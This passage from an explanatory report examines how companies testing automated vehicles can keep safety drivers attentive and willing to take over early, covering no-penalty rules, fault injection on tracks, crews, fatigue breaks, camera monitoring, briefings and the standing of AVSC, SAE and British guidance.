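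Published counts of crashes and disengagements leave out near misses in which neither the driver nor the system reacted. If a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist whom the system never detected, and the driver is looking the other way, there is no crash or takeover to report. Zhao and colleagues describe such cases as false negatives, dangerous situations that end well through luck. A company could search its logs for very close passes.

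Even with complete logs, companies would find it hard to measure the share of dangerous failures that drivers miss. To show with 95% confidence that this share is no more than 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 dangerous failures in a row with none missed. At one failure per 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles of driving. A fleet of 100 drivers, each covering 22,000 miles a year, would need almost 14 years. The company would replace the software many times in that period, so the result would mostly describe old versions.

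## Working arrangements that reduce the conflict

A company can change the conditions that lead drivers to wait too long to take over, stop watching or misjudge the car, even if it never knows exactly how many dangerous failures they miss. Most of these changes cost little compared with a serious crash like the one in Tempe, which halted Uber's road tests for about nine months. The evidence for each measure is thin, and much of it comes from companies describing their own programmes.

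### Removing the driver's reasons to wait

The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed had to balance safety against the quality of takeover data. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, simplifies the job in its published practice (AVSC, 2019) by making safe operation the driver's "sole responsibility". It also recommends training drivers to take control before a situation becomes unsafe.

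A company can make this a written rule that drivers may take over at any time, if they have any doubt, and that nobody may ask them to wait. The rule is very easy to write, and a driver can point to it when a manager wants fewer takeovers. But it won't help much if needless takeovers still lead to awkward conversations. In the earlier example, that small penalty raised a driver's threshold for taking over from 0.1% to about 1%.

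The company therefore also has to promise not to penalise drivers for needless takeovers, and keep takeover counts away from whoever decides pay, shifts and promotion. Engineers can work from records that don't name the drivers. A trainer may still need to speak to a driver who swerved without checking the next lane, but only about the swerve. Managers can appraise drivers by their driving test results and by whether they watch the road.

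Waymo applies similar reasoning to tiredness. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) recommends that drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume supervising. Employers should not use the ratings to judge performance, because drivers would then have a reason to overstate their alertness. Judging drivers by takeover counts creates the same problem, since a driver can improve the count by waiting longer before taking over. The paper gives no data on how honestly drivers answer, so the comparison supports the reasoning behind a no-penalty rule but does not show that such a rule works.

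Contractors can undermine such a rule. Waymo's test drivers work for transport companies, which appraise the drivers' performance. A promise from the developer does little to protect drivers if the contractor ranks them by automated miles, so the contract between the two companies has to include the rule.

Drivers might also take over too often. If one takeover in 100,000 causes a collision, as in the earlier example, a driver who goes from one takeover per 100 miles to two adds 0.1 collisions per million miles. But if the system fails dangerously once per 10,000 miles, and the driver now misses 0.5% of those failures instead of 1%, the change also prevents 0.5 collisions per million miles. With these invented figures, the rule prevents more collisions than it causes, but its benefit is smaller if drivers swerve when they could brake gently.

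### Letting the car fail away from the public

Early takeovers create extra work, and companies can object that they slow development. If the drivers of 50 cars each make ten extra takeovers a day, engineers receive 500 extra recordings. If automatic replay clears 95% of them and an engineer spends ten minutes on each of the other 25, the extra review takes just over four hours a day, which a company with 50 test cars can probably staff.

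Replay is unreliable when the outcome depends on another person's reaction. Engineers can stage some of these scenes on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the cyclist, and let the car continue well past the point at which a driver should take over on a road. They can also cause failures on purpose, for example by disabling a sensor, which is called *fault injection*. AVSC recommends fault injection for training drivers on closed courses but says companies should never use it to evaluate them on public roads.

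Telling a safety driver to wait and see what the vehicle does on a public road is much like fault injection. The company doesn't create the fault, but it lets a suspected one develop near people who haven't agreed to take part in the test.

Tracks are expensive, and a staged scene may lack the reflection or shadow that confused the car. Some faults will therefore take longer to find than if drivers had waited to take over on the road. The objection is right to that extent, and the company has to accept the delay in exchange for safer testing.

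Track sessions can also help measure how well drivers supervise. If each of 100 drivers faced 20 unannounced faults a year and none missed any, the company could be 95% confident that its drivers miss less than about 0.15% of such faults on the track. Getting a similar result from real failures on the road could take more than a decade. Drivers expect trouble on a track, so they would probably do worse in traffic. But a driver who misses faults even on the track needs more training before returning to the road.

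### A second person on board

AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing, so the driver can concentrate on safety while a colleague monitors the system and takes notes. The second person roughly doubles the wage cost per mile.

A colleague in the car has plenty of time to notice a driver who looks down for 26.5 seconds, as Rafaela Vasquez once did. A colleague will rarely prevent a crash in the last second, because the colleague has to see the hazard and speak before the driver can react, and the whole margin may be a quarter of a second.

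After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two-person crews, lowered speeds and changed the braking limits. It was sensible to make these changes together, but as a result it is impossible to tell from Uber's later record how much the second person helped.

The main objection to two-person crews is that each person may rely on the other. Waymo found this when it observed its crews and held listening sessions with them. According to Favaro and colleagues, drivers tended to assume that everything was fine until the other crew member mentioned signs of tiredness. But that person sat to one side, couldn't see the driver's face clearly, and was often busy with other tasks. Drivers also took pride in not looking tired, were reluctant to report people they liked, and timed their extra breaks to suit each other.

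These problems are plausible, and they could cancel the benefit of adding a colleague. If a driver alone misses 1% of dangerous failures and a colleague prevents half of those misses, the pair miss 0.5%. But if the driver relaxes because of the colleague and their own miss rate rises to 2%, preventing half of those misses only brings the pair back to 1%.

The paper gives no figures for how often this happens, and Waymo has a financial interest in the question because it saves a wage whenever one person drives alone. The findings are better evidence against relying only on a colleague than against having a second person in the car. A company can reduce the problem by giving each person fixed tasks and letting either raise a concern, as AVSC recommends, and by independently checking the driver's alertness.

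Companies also have to decide when to remove the second person. Doing so at the end of early testing may be a mistake, because supervision can become harder as failures become rarer. Under Waymo's framework, new drivers start in pairs, and those who pass an assessment can work alone with certain software releases. Deciding this for each software release makes more sense than setting a single date for the whole fleet, because an update can make a familiar car unpredictable again.

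### Breaks and tiredness

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of supervising, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how rested the driver is. Drivers should also feel able to stop whenever they need to.

Two hours looks long given the research that Calvert and colleagues cite, in which people's vigilance declined within 15 minutes, and sometimes within five, in tasks such as air traffic control and long-distance driving. They also cite a study by Saxby and colleagues, in which fatigue from passive monitoring reduced people's ability to brake or steer in an emergency, but fatigue from constant activity did not.

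Google saw something similar in 2012 and 2013, when it let employees use an early version of its system on freeways after two hours of training. Favaro and colleagues report that the employees knew Google was monitoring them, yet all of them were clearly inattentive at some point, and some fell asleep. Incautious behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and 66% of those longer than 30 minutes.

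Longer sessions would contain more lapses even if attention never declined. If the short sessions lasted 10 minutes and the long ones 40, a constant rate of lapses would raise the 11% to about 37%. The observed figure was higher, which suggests that attention did decline, though the size of the effect depends on the actual session lengths. The employees were also not professional test drivers.

A 15-minute break after every two hours of work takes up 11% of the total time, while the same break after every 30 minutes takes up a third. Two qualified drivers can avoid most of this lost time by swapping seats, as the Oxfordshire bus operators did every hour or two. A driver working alone could alternate between supervising and driving by hand, which Calvert and colleagues describe as a possible way to keep people involved. Test fleets already need some manual driving, for instance to make maps.

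There is less agreement on how long a whole shift should be. AVSC found no definitive research on test drivers, so it refers companies to American limits for other transport workers. These range from eight or nine hours of flying for pilots to 12 hours for railway staff. A company can choose whichever limits it considers most relevant, including long ones.

Waymo's programme covers more than working hours. Its 20 countermeasures include giving tired drivers off-road work and moving shift start times later instead of earlier, because people generally sleep better that way. A driver who reports a sleepiness level of six or more should consider an extra break and then answer the survey again. This self-reporting can work only if drivers don't lose pay for saying they are tired.

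The car can also keep the driver occupied by asking about driving conditions when the driver has had little interaction with it for a while. The driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. If the driver misses a question, the car may ask another, and support staff may intervene after a second miss. Earlier studies found that such tasks help only briefly. Drivers must also be free to ignore a question when traffic demands it, so a driver who misses one may be very attentive.

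A second alert is meant for drivers who switch off the system without noticing, as a dozing Waymo driver apparently did in 2018. It sounds if the driver gives no input after the car changes to manual control, and if there is still no response, the car can notify support staff. The Waymo driver reportedly responded to neither of two alerts, so another may not wake someone in time, and remote staff can do little about a car already drifting off the road.

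### Cameras and enough people to use them

AVSC recommends monitoring drivers, with either live warnings or regular reviews of the recordings. Uber had cameras on its drivers in Tempe but did not regularly review the recordings.

Favaro and colleagues recommend combining software with remote staff to detect driver fatigue. A camera system watches the driver's eyes and head and can respond to signs of fatigue with a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat. It also sends the video to several trained raters, who score the driver's drowsiness independently. The raters periodically check other drivers too. They don't know which videos the software has flagged, so the flag can't influence their scores. If one rater sees severe fatigue during a periodic check, a supervisor should act at once while others verify the score.

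This camera check for drowsiness is well designed, but it probably can't detect when an alert-looking driver fails to realise that action is needed. Favaro and colleagues cite research showing that this can happen even when the driver is looking straight at a hazard with hands on the wheel. They also acknowledge that most studies of these monitoring methods involved other tasks, and that researchers still need to test them on people who supervise automated cars.

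Drivers have good reason to worry that managers will use the cameras for discipline. Waymo's framework keeps the driver's own sleepiness survey separate from performance ratings, but the camera scores are formal ratings of an individual. A driver who is repeatedly fatigued despite extra support may lose permission to operate the vehicles. The company can't rule this out, because it can't leave someone who keeps falling asleep in charge of a test car.

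The company can limit how it uses video of drivers. A written policy could allow discipline for using a phone but not for admitting tiredness, and bar managers from searching the footage for needless takeovers. It should also set out who may watch the recordings and how long the company keeps them. A driver blamed for a late takeover could also use the video to show that they had been watching the road.

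Monitoring drivers by camera requires staff. A remote rater who watches each driver for one minute in every 20 can cover at most 20 drivers, with no time for anything else. One rater could therefore cover one shift of the 38-driver Tesla team that Javier Medrano describes in Houston, but the company would need a different rater for each of the three shifts, as well as a supervisor awake to act on the warnings.

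AVSC sets no maximum number of drivers per supervisor. A fixed ratio would be easy to check but wouldn't ensure that anyone watched the video. A company could instead require supervisors to watch a minimum amount of video and do a minimum number of ride-alongs for each driver, and stop adding drivers when supervisors fall behind. Supervisors under pressure may still skim the video to meet the target, so someone else has to check a sample of their work.

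### Keeping drivers' knowledge up to date

Under AVSC's practice, drivers receive at least one briefing a day on software changes since their last test, the system's known limits, the route and the weather. A ten-minute briefing takes about 2% of an eight-hour shift.

Such a briefing would clearly improve on the rough descriptions that some Chinese drivers received with new versions. But engineers can't warn drivers about faults they don't know about, so an honest briefing would also list what the engineers haven't tested. The company could then use two-person crews and easier routes for a new version's first few days.

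AVSC also recommends a debriefing after each trip. Drivers describe what happened, and staff log the problems and add any limitations to the list for later shifts. A driver's report is then useful even before engineers fix the fault. With a shared list, other drivers would at least have known about the intersection that P15 kept reporting without result. In the earlier example of 100 drivers who together met 17 dangerous failures per software version, every driver could learn from all 17 failures.

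The list of faults can grow too long to remember, so staff need to put the most dangerous ones first. They also need to remove faults once engineers have confirmed the repair, or drivers will keep taking over for problems that no longer exist.

Drivers also need to practise. AVSC recommends periodic refresher training on closed courses, including evasive manoeuvres and fault injection, and written tests on the current hardware and software. The practice sessions would suit the Chinese drivers, who got little from lectures. AVSC doesn't specify how often to retrain, so a company could nominally follow the recommendation with very infrequent sessions.

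Engineers who ride along can explain why the car did something while the driver still remembers it. Chu and colleagues report that drivers got most of their understanding of the technology from engineers, but some had more access to engineers than others. One driver, P17, built relationships with friendly engineers, hoping they would ask to work with him. Assigning engineers to ride with drivers by rota would be fairer, and would also let the people who write the software experience its mistakes.

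An engineer who rides along has less time for programming and may distract the driver with questions. The engineer may also encourage the driver to wait before taking over, because the engineer wants to see what the car does next. The driver needs clear authority to take over without discussing it, and conversations about why the car did something can wait until it has stopped.

### Whom the guidance binds

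None of the main guidance documents on test drivers has the force of law by itself. AVSC calls its practice "entirely voluntary". SAE, which publishes the scale of automation levels, incorporated material from the AVSC practice when it revised its J3018 standard. The revision also raised the standard from an information report to a recommended practice, according to SAE International (2020).

Britain has a government code for automated vehicle trials, supported by standards from BSI, the national standards body. Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* describes the code as non-statutory. The government revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify its requirements for safety drivers, according to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021) gives guidance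 on choosing, training and monitoring safety operators. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), known as PAS 1881, specifies what a company's safety case for a trial should contain.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AVSC practice, November 2019 | Test drivers in Level 4 and 5 vehicles | Voluntary |
| SAE J3018, December 2020 | Road tests of Level 3 to 5 prototypes with a test driver on board | Recommended practice |
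| UK trialling code, revised June 2026 | Trials with a safety driver, at any level of automation | Non-statutory guidance |
| BSI PAS 1884, 2021 | Safety operators in the vehicle or within sight of it | Guidance |
| BSI PAS 1881, March 2026 | Safety cases for trials with a safety driver or operator on board | Specification |

A regulator, insurer or business partner can still require a company to follow one of these documents. AVSC suggests that American states use its practice to question companies that want to test. Outsiders can also check compliance. In December 2021, AVSC reported that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a developer of automated vehicles, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An audit of procedures shows less about what managers do day to day. Uber's written ban on phones, for instance, was stricter than what the company enforced.

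The American documents have a large gap because they exclude Level 2 systems. Neither AVSC's practice nor SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (J3018, 2020) covers Tesla's Project Rodeo testers, who supervise Level 2 software, although their task is much like that of any other safety driver.

Before its 2026 revision, the British *Code of practice automated vehicle trialling* allowed companies to test any level of technology, provided that the safety driver monitored both the road and the vehicle and could take over without being asked. The code always made a trial's organisers responsible for running it safely. Drivers are still subject to traffic law, but this principle makes it harder for a company to treat safety as the driver's responsibility alone.

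PAS 1881, a British document from March 2026, covers the controls that let a driver override the system, both in emergencies and in what BSI calls "proactive takeovers". A company that relies on its drivers as a safety measure therefore has to consider whether the controls work for early takeovers as well as late ones. Checking this could help with faults like the one TuSimple's drivers reported in the steering override, but it doesn't protect a driver whose manager dislikes early takeovers.

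*Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) distinguishes pilots without a safety driver from ordinary trials, which require one who is "ready, able and willing" to resume control. Training, breaks and working controls help make a driver ready and able, but willingness depends partly on what happened the last time the driver took control unnecessarily.
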